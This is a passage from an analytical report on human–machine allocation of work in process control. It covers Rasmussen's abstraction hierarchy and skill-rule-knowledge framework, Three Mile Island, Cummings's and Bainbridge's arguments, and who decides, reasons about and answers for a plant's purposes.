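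Unlike a physical balance, a criterion of this sort can actually be broken. The law of conservation still holds when the readings from a tank don't add up, but a household can break its savings rule. The breach alone doesn't show whether the family spent too much or the rule was too strict for a week when somebody was ill.

The contents of the top two levels vary widely between a power station, a hospital and a manufacturing firm, in examples adapted from Rasmussen and colleagues.

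| | Power station | Hospital | Manufacturing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Supply power at a competitive price with an acceptable return; obey safety and pollution rules | Cure and care for patients; do research; teach; offer staff good working conditions; stay within the law and the budget | Carry out policies on finance, markets and staff; obey tax law, union agreements and worker protection rules |
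| Abstract function, or values and priority measures | Flows of mass, energy and money | Probability of cure; speed against side effects; cost; suffering; relevance to research; flows of patients, staff and funds | Flows of money from sales to salaries and investment, of material from suppliers to customers, and of staff from training to retirement |

### Choosing operations in a hospital

An example with invented numbers shows how the hospital's top two levels work together. A hospital has 100 hours of operating theatre time a week. A hip replacement takes 2 hours and a heart operation takes 5, and there are enough patients waiting for either to fill the week. If the surgeons perform *h* hip replacements and *c* heart operations, a full week satisfies

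2*h* + 5*c* = 100.

Fifty hip replacements satisfy the equation, as do 20 heart operations or a mix of 25 hip replacements and 10 heart operations. The equation rules out a schedule that needs 110 hours, but it does not help the hospital choose among the schedules that fit.

A hospital with 100 hours of theatre time can perform 50 hip replacements or 20 heart operations. The hip replacements would treat more patients, but the heart operations would probably prevent more deaths. If the hospital gives all its time to heart operations, it is acting as if each one were worth at least 2.5 hip replacements. No instrument can measure that figure, and the managers who drew up the schedule may never have thought about it.

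The hospital's other purposes complicate the choice. A rare operation may have more value for research, and surgeons who are teaching students may need longer for each patient. Unused time is also hard to judge. If the surgeons operate for only 80 of the 100 available hours, the timetable doesn't show whether the other 20 are waste or a sensible reserve for emergencies.

### Whose purpose it is

An organisation's purposes often conflict even when everyone accepts all of them. Naikar and colleagues distinguish the reason an organisation exists from the further aims of its members and from limits that society imposes. For example, a transport company exists to carry passengers on time. It may also value profit, safety and comfort, and spending more on safety and comfort can reduce profit.

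A technical plant may seem free of such conflicts partly because of where the analyst drew its boundary. Naikar and colleagues cite Dal Vernon Reising's comparison of hierarchies for a pasteurisation plant and the company that owned it. The plant's purposes concerned production, while a hierarchy for the whole company also has to cover aims such as profit and safety. Rasmussen and colleagues mention that a power company seeking a better return may use its waste heat for district heating, greenhouses or breeding salmon. An analyst who considers only the boiler and the turbine will miss those purposes.

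People may also disagree about which purposes count. Naikar and colleagues describe a study by Catherine Burns and Vicente of the groups involved in designing a nuclear control room. An ergonomist might see a console as a workspace that must be comfortable, while a structural engineer might see it as furniture that must be strong. The groups had very different goals at the top of the hierarchy but shared many physical components at the bottom.

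Suppose a factory is considering a night shift. The owners want more output from machines they have already paid for. Some workers want the extra pay, and others want to sleep at night. The regulator is concerned about working hours and accidents, and the neighbours about noise. They could all accept the same figures for the factory's capacity, wages and noise, and still disagree about whether the night shift would serve its purpose. More measurements might settle a disagreement about noise levels, but someone with the authority to decide has to determine how much the neighbours' sleep should count.

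An organisation's priorities can be hard even to discover. Rasmussen and colleagues explain that people rarely deduce working practices from high-level goals. They try things, keep what works, and gradually turn it into rules, which Rasmussen and colleagues compare to "survival of the fittest". In familiar circumstances, staff follow the rules without thinking about the goals behind them. Naikar and colleagues warn that workers may explain a practice with reasons that had nothing to do with its design, and advise analysts to consult policy documents and senior managers as well. This may recover the original reasons, but analysts may then mistake management's purposes for those of the whole organisation.

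"Reasoning at the level of purpose" thus means different things in a plant and in an institution. In the heated tank, it meant checking measured flows against balances to serve a goal somebody had already set, and a wet pipe confirmed the answer. In the hospital, it means weighing lives, pain, research and staff welfare against one another while the people affected disagree about how much each matters. A person or a program could be very good at checking balances but poor at weighing values. Power station operators sometimes have to do both, as when they decide during a disturbance whether maintaining the power supply is worth the risk of damaging the turbine.

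## Skill, rule and knowledge, and the division of work built on them

During a single disturbance, a power station operator may turn a control by habit, follow a written procedure, and reason about a fault that nobody has seen before. Rasmussen's skill-rule-knowledge framework, best known from a 1983 article, distinguishes between these activities. It describes the person controlling the plant, while the abstraction hierarchy describes the plant itself. Many people have used the framework to divide work between humans and machines, but it supports less of that division than it seems to.

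### The three kinds of behaviour

*Skill-based behaviour* runs without conscious control once a person has formed an intention. A cyclist who decides to turn left leans and steers in one smooth movement, and could not explain exactly how. Rasmussen thought the body controls fast movements mainly by feedforward, sending out a prepared pattern based on an internal model of the surroundings, because the senses are too slow to correct the movement midway. He cites the psychologist Richard Pew, who studied people tracking a regular back-and-forth motion. When the motion reached between half a cycle and one cycle a second, they stopped correcting errors and began to generate the pattern themselves.

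In *rule-based behaviour*, a person follows a stored rule to put such routines in order. The rule may come from experience, a colleague, a written procedure or the person's own earlier reasoning. A cook following a recipe has a goal but rarely needs to think about it, because the situation that calls for the recipe already implies the goal. People can usually say which rule they are following, unlike the cyclist, who cannot describe how he balances.

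*Knowledge-based behaviour* begins when no known rule fits. The person states the goal explicitly, thinks of possible plans, and tests each one against the goal by trying it or by predicting its effects with a mental model. An operator reasons this way when a feedwater pump fails and no procedure covers the loss. This reasoning is slow because people can attend to only a few parts of a problem at once. Rasmussen also observed that they seldom stop partway through a line of reasoning to go back and try another.

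People combine the three kinds. A driver in a strange town might plan a detour, stop at a red light and steer between parked cars within a minute. Someone following a rule may also reason separately about whether it is having the right effect. Rasmussen admitted that the boundary between skill and rule is blurred and depends on the person's training and attention.

Practice moves work from knowledge towards skill. Rasmussen compared his categories with the phases of learning described by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which begin with conscious thought and end with automatic performance. A learner driver may have to reason about what the clutch does, then follow the instructor's sequence of steps, and some months later change gear while talking. The task is the same throughout, so a "skill-based task" is shorthand for a task that trained people usually do by skill.

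The safety researcher James Reason based a classification of errors on these distinctions, as Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* explains. Slips and lapses occur in skill-based behaviour, as when an operator means to press one button but presses the one next to it. In a rule-based mistake, the operator acts as intended but follows the wrong rule, and in a knowledge-based mistake, the operator's reasoning is wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that clear labels and a good layout reduce slips but cannot prevent mistakes, which limit people's performance more in unanticipated events.

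### Signals, signs and symbols

Skill-based behaviour uses *signals*, which are continuous quantities that guide movement directly, such as the distance between a car and the edge of its lane. Rule-based behaviour uses *signs*, which indicate a state that calls for a known action, by convention or from experience. Knowledge-based behaviour uses *symbols*, which stand for concepts tied to how the system works, so a person can reason or calculate with them. Signs can trigger or change a stored rule, but people cannot use them to invent a new rule or predict how a plant will respond to an unfamiliar fault.

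Surfing Complexity gives a thermometer as an example of a signal and a traffic light as an example of a sign, and its author has to read a computer service's error log as symbols. Rasmussen held that the difference generally depends on the viewer's intentions and expectations, though these examples make it look like a property of the display. An engineer who wonders why a traffic light has stayed red for ten minutes, for example, is no longer using it as a sign.

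Rasmussen's example uses one dial in all three ways. A flowmeter shows how much fluid is passing through a pipe with a valve, and a mark on the dial shows the intended flow, or set point.

To hold the flow at the set point, an operator watches the needle and keeps adjusting the valve to close the gap between the needle and the mark. He uses the reading as a signal and doesn't need to think about what is in the pipe.

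He can also use the dial as a sign, with different rules for an open and a closed valve. If the valve is open, he adjusts the flow unless the needle is at the set point. If the valve is closed but the needle shows some flow, he recalibrates the meter, because such a reading usually means the meter is out of adjustment.

Suppose the operator recalibrates the meter and the needle still shows flow. He has no rules left to apply and has to treat the reading as a symbol, which represents fluid moving through a pipe. If the meter is right and the valve is closed, fluid must be getting through, perhaps because of a leak. The same reading that prompted him to recalibrate a few minutes ago is now evidence about the plant. Following the rule could also have hidden the fault, because if he had set the needle to zero while fluid was leaking past the valve, the dial would have looked normal afterwards.

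### A procedure that had not been written

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how hard it can be to stop reading signs. The pressuriser is a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. A relief valve at the top opened as it should and then stuck open. The reactor was losing water through the valve, but steam forming elsewhere in the cooling system pushed water up into the pressuriser, so its gauge showed a high level. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically to add more.

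One of the operators, Edward Frederick, later explained this reading to Congress. He said the instruments were designed to indicate accidents the designers had anticipated, and that he had interpreted the level using an emergency procedure based on those accidents. For other accidents, the indications were insufficient and could lead to wrong inferences. In Rasmussen's terms, Frederick had read the level as a sign. Reading it as a symbol would have required him to reconcile it with other facts, such as the falling pressure.

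His colleague Craig Faust described the search for a rule. Several procedures seemed possible, but no single one covered what was happening, and the one they needed had not been written. "So we were still trying to determine which procedure to go by," he said. Both men were explaining their decisions after a famous accident, so their testimony is imperfect evidence of what they thought at the time. But it fits what they did with the pumps, and it supports Rasmussen's point that people find it hard to stop looking for a rule that does not exist.

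### The argument for a division of work

These distinctions suggest a way to divide work between people and machines. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines can take over skill-based and rule-based work.
2. Machines cannot do knowledge-based reasoning in unfamiliar situations.
3. Decisions about purpose need knowledge-based reasoning.
4. So people keep the upper levels of the abstraction hierarchy.

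The second premise is older than the framework. In 1951 a National Research Council committee produced the Fitts list, which describes what people and machines each do better. According to the list, machines are better at fast, accurate deduction, and people are better at inductive reasoning and judgement. Critics have since objected that such lists encourage engineers to treat people and machines as substitutes for each other.

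Sheridan adapted the framework to supervisory control by pairing each kind of behaviour with a computer aid. In the version shown in TU Delft's lecture slides, *Cyber Ergonomics Cognitive Models*, the operator can request a demonstration for skill-based work, a rule for rule-based work, and advice for knowledge-based work. The most demanding reasoning still falls to the supervisor. The National Research Council chapter on supervisory control, of which Sheridan was a principal author, says that good performance in such jobs requires "relatively complex inference processes".

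This, together with the belief at the time that people handled non-routine circumstances better than computers, comes close to the first two premises. But Sheridan's arrangement does not support the conclusion. The computer contributes to all three kinds of behaviour, including by advising on unfamiliar problems. The supervisor's ultimate goals also still come from outside, so most of his hard reasoning is about how to meet a purpose somebody else has set.

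The fullest allocation of work comes from Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) adds a fourth kind of behaviour, expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge under widely different and uncertain conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many system failures is therefore more of an expert than one who has flown for just as long without any. Cummings also ranks the four kinds by uncertainty, which is lowest for skill and highest for expertise.

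| Kind of behaviour | Example from aviation | Cummings's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Holding heading, altitude and airspeed | Best candidate for automation, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule | Finding and following the right procedure when an engine light comes on | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge | Deciding to land on the Hudson River after both engines failed, as an airline captain did in 2009 | Automation can help to organise, filter and combine data |
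| Expertise | Judging a failure with many unknowns, after experience of many others | Human reasoning is superior, with automation as a teammate |

Cummings's case for automating skills rests partly on a misreading of Rasmussen. She quotes him as saying that skilled movement responds to an error signal, the difference between the actual and the intended state, and remarks that control engineers learn this too. But in the sentence she quotes from, Rasmussen says that skilled performance works this way "only occasionally", and he goes on to limit it to slow, accurate movements such as drawing. An autopilot fits this exception well because it corrects errors in heading and altitude. This does not show how easily engineers could automate other skills, such as catching a ball or playing the violin.

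Her examples are more convincing than the definition. Autopilots hold a plane steady for far longer than a person can, and driverless mining trucks work day and night in any weather. The trucks repeat their routes so precisely that engineers program in some variation to keep them from wearing ruts in the road.

Cummings is more cautious about rules. A computer carries out a procedure more consistently than any person, but it depends on its sensors to select the right one. Programs that look for the best solution can use only the variables their designers included, so a route planner may send a driver along the shortest road even when an accident has blocked it. She thinks people and computers should often share rule-based work, so in her version the first premise holds only under certain conditions.

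Cummings wrote in 2014 that knowledge-based reasoning, and especially expertise, was beyond computers "for now". She has kept this view as computers have changed. In *Informing Autonomous System Design Through the Lens of Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-Based Behaviors* (2018), she offers the framework as a way for people from different technical backgrounds to think about how to divide work between humans and computers. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she argues that machine learning lacks top-down reasoning, the use of expectations to fill in what the senses miss. Drivers reason this way when they infer where the lane runs under a patch of snow.

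Cummings stated the division most plainly in a 2024 lecture, where she said that people are good at inductive and abstract thinking and AI is good at lower-level decisions if it has the right data (Elon University, *Missy Cummings shows risks of unfettered AI in Voices of Discovery lecture*). In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she applies her four kinds of behaviour to AI agents and argues that generative AI, which produces text or images, shows neither of the upper two. Much of her evidence comes from tests of GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, so it is weak evidence about newer systems. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she still rejects putting language models in control of weapons or inside nuclear reactors, because their answers to the same question can vary.

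Sheridan's later work treats allocation more flexibly. A ten-step scale associated with him runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. In 2000, he and two colleagues wrote that designers could apply the scale separately to perception, thought and action. For example, a machine might collect information almost unaided while a person makes the decision. Cummings, citing another of his articles from that year, writes that such scales were never meant as rigid design criteria.

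Neither argues for the conclusion as stated above. Cummings's 2014 article never mentions the abstraction hierarchy, and it allocates work by uncertainty rather than purpose. But a reader who hears that people do the "abstract thinking" and machines make the "lower-level decisions" can easily take this to mean the upper and lower levels of Rasmussen's hierarchy. Justifying that reading requires the third premise.

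### Purpose by rule, equipment by reasoning

A machine can make a decision about purpose by following a simple rule. A reactor's safety trip shuts it down when a measurement passes a set limit. This puts one functional purpose, safety, ahead of another, producing electricity. At Three Mile Island, the trip shut the reactor down within about ten seconds of the turbine stopping.

The stuck valve was much harder to handle. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve behind it and stopped the loss of water. The light on the control panel showed only that the controls had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether it had closed. Finding the fault meant working out from temperatures and pressures what one component was doing, which is a question of physical function. An engineer who wants to know why such a valve has jammed must consider dirt, wear and the shape of its parts.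 That is knowledge-based reasoning about physical form, the lowest level of the hierarchy, and the valve's purpose may be clear throughout.

The other combinations are also easy to find. A maintenance worker who changes a filter behind the boiler every month is following a rule about physical form. A hospital deciding which patients to move first in a flood nobody planned for needs knowledge-based reasoning about its purposes. But in an ordinary week, the same hospital may set priorities by rule, dividing operating time between hip and heart surgery by copying last week's schedule.

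Several of Cummings's own examples involve uncertainty but a settled purpose. She classes recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves as knowledge-based reasoning, although the driver only has to work out what the object is. The captain over the Hudson faced far greater uncertainty, but he had to decide how to save his passengers, by landing on the river or at a nearby airport, and not whether to save them. Her 2025 example of a factory in Iraq, which the United States bombed in 1991, comes closer to the kind of case the third premise requires. A sign identified it as a baby milk factory, but the US said that it made biological weapons. Anyone deciding whether to bomb it had to judge both what the building was and what would count as a legitimate target.

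Vicente and Rasmussen need both schemes to design a display. They use the abstraction hierarchy to describe the plant's constraints and the skill, rule and knowledge framework to describe how people process information. The top level of the hierarchy is the most general description of what the plant is for, while the top level of the framework is the kind of thinking people use when practice and rules are not enough. The two are easy to confuse because Rasmussen also called the three kinds of behaviour "levels" and drew knowledge-based behaviour at the top of his diagram, next to goals.

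By Rasmussen's definition, a person who reasons in a knowledge-based way has a goal explicitly in mind, so all such reasoning involves a purpose. The third premise is the converse, that every decision about purpose needs knowledge-based reasoning. This does not follow from the definition, though it may seem true because its converse is.

The safety trip only carries out a decision that people made earlier. Engineers had to reason about safety and supply before they chose the limit, so the knowledge-based work took place in a design office. Many rules originate this way, and a defender could cite this in reply, but it credits the reasoning to the designer, not the supervisor. Staff also sometimes arrive at a rule by keeping whatever worked, without anyone having reasoned about its purpose.

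The third premise is true only of decisions about purpose in situations that no rule fits. The argument therefore supports a different conclusion. If machines can do skill-based and rule-based work but cannot reason in unfamiliar situations, people keep the unfamiliar cases at every level of the hierarchy. They would deal with the jammed valve as well as the flooded hospital, and the machine would make any choice between purposes that a tested rule can settle. Rasmussen's 1983 article fits this version better, since he expected the operator in supervisory control to face tasks at several levels between equipment and overall purpose.

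### Bainbridge's objection

Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that this arrangement may leave people unable to do the work it reserves for them. Operators need to know the plant well to work out what to do in a rare emergency. They build up that knowledge by controlling the plant and seeing what happens, and they remember best what they use often. If a machine does the ordinary work, they get little practice, yet when it hands control back to them, something has probably gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the problem might not show in the first generation of supervisors because they, unlike their successors, had controlled plants by hand before automation.

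The objection is a serious one for Cummings's scheme. She wants people to do the work that needs expertise, which she says they gain by handling failures under varied conditions. But if automation handles more of the failures, fewer people will get the experience that made the better pilot in her example an expert. An airline could rely on experienced captains for a generation before it noticed that too few younger pilots could replace them.

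Supervisors may also fail to notice when they need to intervene. In 2014, Cummings put the limit of sustained attention at 20 to 30 minutes. In a later experiment she described to Physics Today, people drove a simulated car for four hours, and their brain activity dropped on average after about 20 minutes, even though they were driving the car themselves. A person who only watches an automated system has even less to keep them alert.

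Even an alert and skilled supervisor may have too little time to act. In 2023, a Russian jet flew close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. In Cummings's account of the loss, the drone had no rule for protecting itself, and communication delays kept its supervisors from stepping in. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) uses the term "latent functionality gap" for cases in which designers overestimate an AI system and people unexpectedly have to do part of its job, possibly without the time or resources for it.

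Bainbridge proposed that operators practise by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, by training on a simulator. She recognised that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies as well as set responses. This would preserve some skill, but the employer would have to pay for practice that seems unnecessary while the automation works.

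Vicente and Rasmussen propose helping operators handle unanticipated events with a display that shows the plant's constraints. They start from the control theory principle that a complex system needs a complex controller. Even when a machine takes over, the designer, the machine or the operator still has to deal with the plant's complexity. A good display makes the operators' share of this work easier, but it cannot by itself give them experience of how the plant responds to their actions.

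Other researchers want people to stay involved in the ordinary work. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) argue that computer systems containing expert knowledge can leave the professionals who use them to make decisions with less knowledge of their own. They call for systems that teach their users during the work. Cummings similarly recommends collaboration, and cites an experiment in which one operator controlled several robots in a search task. Results were up to 50 per cent better when the operator could coach the automation than when it worked alone.

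This result shows that a person can improve a machine's work, but it doesn't show that the person keeps the skill to work without the machine. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) report from their own studies that access to AI tools can also make people perform much worse in safety-critical work. They cite an experiment in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. If supervisors misjudge their own performance in the same way, they may not notice that they are losing the skills they would need in an emergency.

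Engineers could instead try to automate the rare cases too, so that nobody needs the lost practice. That would require a machine that can reason well in situations its designers did not foresee, and by the second premise, no such machine exists.

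## What it can mean to occupy a level

In Rasmussen's hierarchy, a person and a machine can occupy the same level at the same time, whereas some other hierarchies allow only one occupant per level. So even if people have kept the upper levels and machines the lower ones, a machine that reasons well about unforeseen faults and about what a plant is for would not necessarily replace the supervisor.

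### Strata, layers and echelons

Mesarović, Macko and colleagues (1970), in *Theory of hierarchical, multilevel, systems*, separate three meanings of "level". A railway has levels in all three.

*Levels of description*, or strata, are accounts of one system in different terms. A planner describes the railway as passengers moving between towns, an engineer as trains and signals, and a metallurgist as steel under stress.

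*Levels of decision complexity*, or layers, divide a hard decision into a series of easier ones, each of which settles part of the next. A railway, for example, first decides to run a train every 10 minutes. It then assigns trains and platforms to fit that timetable, and finally a driver adjusts the speed to arrive on time. Different people usually make these decisions, but one person can make all of them, as the owner of a model railway does.

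*Levels of organization*, or echelons, consist of separate decision-makers, some of whom direct others. IEEE's *Multilevel systems* describes an arrangement in which a lower unit receives limits from the unit above, solves its own smaller problem within them, and reports the solution. For example, a national control centre might allow a regional office to send 6 trains an hour through a tunnel and let the office choose which ones. If the railway gives the office's work to a computer, the staff there lose their positions.

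People still use "level" in more than one of these ways. *Engineering hierarchical complex systems* (2012) defines a level as a point of view on a system, then adds that a level may represent a position in a decision hierarchy.

Rasmussen and Lind classed the levels of the abstraction hierarchy as strata in 1982, but thought that Mesarović and colleagues had not clearly separated hierarchies of decision-making from hierarchies of goals. They considered this distinction essential for dividing work between the operator and the computer. In the heated tank, for example, the goal of keeping the heater covered serves the higher goal of delivering warm water. One controller could pursue both goals, or two operators of equal rank could take one each, so the higher goal does not need a higher-ranking decision-maker.

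Any number of people and machines can use the same description at once, so a computer that checks the tank's mass balance does not stop the operator from checking it too. Researchers have also applied the five levels to groups, as in *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams* (2006), a study of two teams that distribute energy.

So a machine that starts to reason about a plant's purpose does not displace anyone from the level of functional purpose. The plant's owner may still decide that one reasoner about purpose is enough and dismiss the operator. The owner would have to justify that organizational change on grounds such as cost or safety, because the abstraction hierarchy gives no reason for or against it.

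### Who does what comes last

Rasmussen and Lind describe control as the joint work of the operator, the automatic control system and the designer, whose earlier decisions still shape what the other two do. Designers usually automated whatever had a clear structure and left the operator to cope with the rest. Rasmussen and Lind call this "clearly inadequate", even when designers make great efforts to write instructions for abnormal situations.

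Under this proposal, designers would wait until the end of the design to divide decision-making among themselves, operators and computers. They first describe the plant as flows of mass and energy for each way of running it, and identify which measurements would reveal a disturbance. Next they work out what control the plant needs and what decisions that control involves. They then list the strategies that could produce each decision. Finally, they compare what each strategy demands with what designers, operators and computers can supply.

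The strategies for finding a fault show why the order matters. In a *symptomatic search*, the searcher compares the readings with patterns that known faults produce. In a *topographic search*, the searcher compares each part of the plant with its normal working, which can reveal a fault nobody has seen before but requires more memory and inference. Whether diagnosis suits people or computers therefore depends on the strategy, because each strategy makes different demands.

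Rasmussen and Lind suggest that an expert and a computer might use these strategies in opposite orders. The expert starts with familiar symptoms, which may lead to the answer quickly, and switches to a topographic search when he sees that they are unreliable. The computer starts with the topographic search. When it can narrow the fault no further, it prompts the operator for information its sensors cannot supply, such as where somebody recently made a repair.

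A 1982 proposal for complex emergencies had the operator and the computer consider the same problem in parallel, at the same level, and pass the roles of decision-maker and monitor back and forth. The proposal was based on doubt that designers could fix the division of work in advance at all, since whether the operator or the computer was better suited to the work might change several times during one decision.

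### The decision ladder

To divide a decision between several parties, a designer needs to know its steps. Rasmussen's decision ladder sets them out, from noticing that something needs attention, up through the weighing of goals, and down again to an action. The operator in charge of the leaking tank could go through it as follows:

1. *Activation.* An alarm sounds because the water level is falling.
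2. *Observation.* He reads the meters, which show 5 kilograms a second coming in, 5 reaching the customer and 5.5 passing through the outlet pump.
3. *Identification.* He concludes that water is escaping from the outlet pipe.
4. *Interpretation.* He works out that the reserve will last 30 minutes, and that the heater will be exposed before then.
5. *Evaluation.* He weighs the customer's supply against stopping the pump so that the crew can repair the pipe at once.
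6. *Choice of a target state.* He decides to maintain the supply, which means holding the level steady until the crew is ready.
7. *Planning.* He calculates that the inflow must rise to 5.5 kilograms a second, and checks that the heater can supply 460 kilowatts.
8. *Execution.* He raises the inflow.

Rasmussen used recordings of operators talking aloud to develop the ladder, as he did for the five levels. Rasmussen and Lind report that the recordings revealed little about how the operators thought. But the operators kept stating what they had learned, as in "the pipe is leaking". Each statement is the result of one step and the starting point of the next, which makes it a natural point to hand the work to someone else. One person can identify the leak and tell another, who plans the response without repeating the search.

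People rarely go through every step of the ladder. An operator who has dealt with the same alarm many times may go straight from hearing it to raising the inflow. Such shortcuts make experienced people fast, but can mislead them when an unfamiliar fault sets off a familiar alarm. For example, if a faulty gauge set off this alarm, the extra water could overfill the tank. Rasmussen and Goodstein think mostly novices use the complete sequence, and they want displays to lead experienced operators through more of it.

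Rasmussen and Lind present the ladder as a map of possible routes and do not claim that people think in this order. The ladder also does not depend on who or what makes the decision, since Rasmussen and Goodstein define the decision-maker as "human or computer".

The ladder is easy to confuse with the abstraction hierarchy because both have goals at the top. The two are also related. A person going up the ladder combines readings into a more abstract account of the plant, and a person coming down it looks for functions and then equipment to carry out the plan. But a rung of the ladder is a task that a person or machine does at a particular time. If a computer identifies the leak, the operator may no longer have to, but both can still use a description from the hierarchy, such as the mass balance.

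### Three ways to share a decision

Rasmussen and Goodstein describe three ways for the designer, the operator and the computer to share the ladder.

The parties can pursue *separate subgoals*. Designers don't leave a disturbance to people if it develops too fast or could do too much harm. They study a representative set of such disturbances, find measurements that identify them, and build in an automatic response. The operators keep up production within the limits of this protection. Each party works through its own decision ladder and, in principle, needs nothing from the other.

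With *pre-planned instructions*, the designer and the operators do different steps of the same ladder. The operators identify what has happened, because the symptoms vary too much for a designer to list. They then look up the event in instructions the designer wrote beforehand. Rasmussen and Goodstein note that the operators take the priority of the goals, as well as the plan of action, from these instructions.

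The operator works out the state of the equipment, and the stored instructions determine which purpose comes first, which reverses the common belief about people and purposes. After the Three Mile Island accident, some engineers proposed moving the diagnosis into the instructions too. Operators would identify the plant's condition by following a prepared sequence, which Rasmussen and Goodstein compare to a "naturalist field guide", so they would be applying the designer's rules at nearly every step.

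They prefer *interactive decision making*, in which the designer gives the operators his models of the plant and a computer to run them. On the way up the ladder, the computer locates the disturbance, and the operators compare its report with what they know about recent maintenance before choosing between the goals. On the way down, the computer can show which combinations of pumps and valves would perform a function and which are available. It may also carry out the chosen sequence automatically.

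With an automatic response or pre-planned instructions, the designer chooses between goals in advance, while in interactive decision making the operator chooses during the event. The tank, the pumps and the levels of description could be identical in all three arrangements.

The wording of a message can also shift the choice from the operator to the computer. "Pump B is available" leaves the decision to the operator, while "start pump B" nearly makes it for him. Rasmussen and Goodstein list a range from neutral messages through advice, recommendations and instructions to direct orders, and observe that the form of a message implicitly allocates authority and responsibility. A computer could therefore take over much of a decision without any change in its official role if its reports gradually became recommendations and operators stopped questioning them.

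### Where the operator's purpose comes from

Like Sheridan's supervisor, the operator in these arrangements does not choose what the plant is for. Rasmussen and Goodstein write that the production requirements, the risk targets and the limits on dangerous releases "are given" at the top level of the hierarchy. They also expect these goals to change over the years because of risk management decisions, new regulations and the market. An owner might contract to supply 400 megawatts, a regulator might limit chimney emissions, and a designer would turn both into target values for the operator.

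Even in interactive decision making, operators choose priorities based on how they perceive the company's policies. An operator might cut the station's output from 400 megawatts to 300 to protect a damaged turbine, but he has no say in how much electricity the town should have.

Applying a purpose can involve partly choosing it. If the policy includes both supply and safety but does not rank them for the case at hand, the operator who cuts the output decides how much each counts that night. Rasmussen and Goodstein deliberately leave this choice to the operator, but it is much narrower than the phrase "people keep the purpose" suggests. Most of the people who determined the purpose of a power station never worked in its control room, so a machine could take over the supervisor's job without taking over theirs.

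### Four senses of occupying a level

To say that people "occupy" the level of purpose can therefore mean several things. The four senses below are this report's proposal for clarifying the claim, and neither Rasmussen nor Mesarović and colleagues list them.

- *Having the description* means being able to describe the system in the terms of that level and use the description. Someone has the level of abstract function for the tank if he can use its mass balance to detect a leak.
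- *Reasoning better with it* means reaching the right conclusion more often, or sooner, than the alternative.
- *Being entitled to decide* means that the rules of the organization or the law give effect to one's choice.
- *Answering for the result* means having to explain the decision afterwards and accept the consequences, such as losing a licence or paying damages.

One person may have all four, as when a shopkeeper who knows her trade decides what to stock and pays for what doesn't sell. But they can easily be divided among different people. A junior doctor may understand a case better than the consultant who is entitled to choose the treatment. A minister may have to resign over a decision that an official made without the minister's knowledge.

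The four meanings also differ in how a newcomer affects those already at the level. Any number of agents can have a description of the system at a given level. Reasoning better is relative, so a machine can overtake a person whose reasoning hasn't got worse. Several people can be entitled to decide together, but they need a rule for disagreements, such as a majority vote. Several people can also be answerable for one result, though each may then try to blame the others.

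Claims about people and machines also often fail to distinguish "only humans do it" from "humans do it better". A single machine that does the job refutes the first claim. Testing the second requires comparing humans and machines on the same cases, and the result may change with the type of case or with newer machines.

Suppose an operator and a computer each diagnose the same 100 faults. The operator gets 90 right and the computer 80, so the operator is better at diagnosis but is not the only one doing it. A new computer then gets 95 right. The operator is no longer better, although he can still diagnose faults as well as before. He may also still be useful. If he gets only 1 of the new computer's 5 errors wrong too, at least one of them is right in 99 cases. But when they disagree, somebody needs a way to tell which to believe, and without one the pair could do worse than the computer alone.

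Neither claim fits entitlement very well. If the law allows only a licensed operator to restart a reactor, a computer may not restart it, even if it would choose a better moment. A test of skill could give lawmakers a reason to change the law, but the test would not change it by itself.

### An automatic reactor shutdown

A reactor's safety trip, which puts safety ahead of producing electricity, is a good test of the four senses because it is old and simple. When a reading passes the limit, a circuit releases control rods into the core, and the rods stop the chain reaction.

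The engineers who chose the circuit's limit had a description at the level of functional purpose, but the circuit has none. It compares a reading with a limit, and nothing in it represents safety or the supply of electricity. Much the same circuit, with a different sensor and limit, could stop a washing machine from overflowing. The circuit therefore acts on a choice between purposes without occupying the level of functional purpose, even in the weakest sense.

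Whether an operator or an automatic shutdown circuit is more skilled depends on the case. Suppose a fault will damage the fuel in 5 seconds, and an operator needs 30 seconds to read the instruments and decide. The circuit is better at shutting the reactor down in time, though it does not reason at all. The shutdown is also not something only humans do. But the operator may know that a high reading is false because a technician is testing the gauge, which the circuit cannot take into account. The operator may also notice a dangerous condition for which nobody set a limit.

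An operator with that knowledge can still misjudge the trip. Rasmussen and Goodstein report that mistaken overruling of automatic safety actions is one of the main difficulties in predicting plant safety. An operator who wrongly believes that a reading is false can remove the protection when the plant needs it.

The designer chose the limit within the regulator's requirements, and the plant's rules allow the circuit to trip the reactor at that limit without anyone's consent. Operators usually have instructions to watch the trip and intervene if it fails. If the rules let an operator shut the reactor down by hand whenever he thinks fit, but require a manager's permission to block the trip, he is entitled to put safety ahead of supply on his own judgement, but not supply ahead of safety.

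The circuit cannot be held responsible for the result. Rasmussen and Goodstein regard responsibility as clearly defined in the simple arrangement with separate subgoals, because the designer is responsible for protecting the plant and the operators are responsible for production. Responsibility is much less clear when operators are told to watch the trip and intervene, because the designer and operator then share one decision, though the operator may never have received the designer's reasons.

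If the supervisor blocks the trip because he thinks a gauge is faulty, and the reading turns out to be right, he will have to explain himself to an inquiry. He would be answering for a decision about the plant's purpose, though he never had the description he needed to make it well. The designer who left out the reasons, and the owner who ran the plant without them, should have to answer too.

Suppose the owner replaces the circuit with an AI system that can explain what the station is for and why the limit is where it is. Like the operator, and unlike the circuit, it would have the description. Tests might show that it judges doubtful readings better or worse than he does, but neither result would entitle it to raise the limit. The owner and the regulator would have to decide that, and also who is accountable if the new limit proves too high.

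## What experiments show about people and functional information

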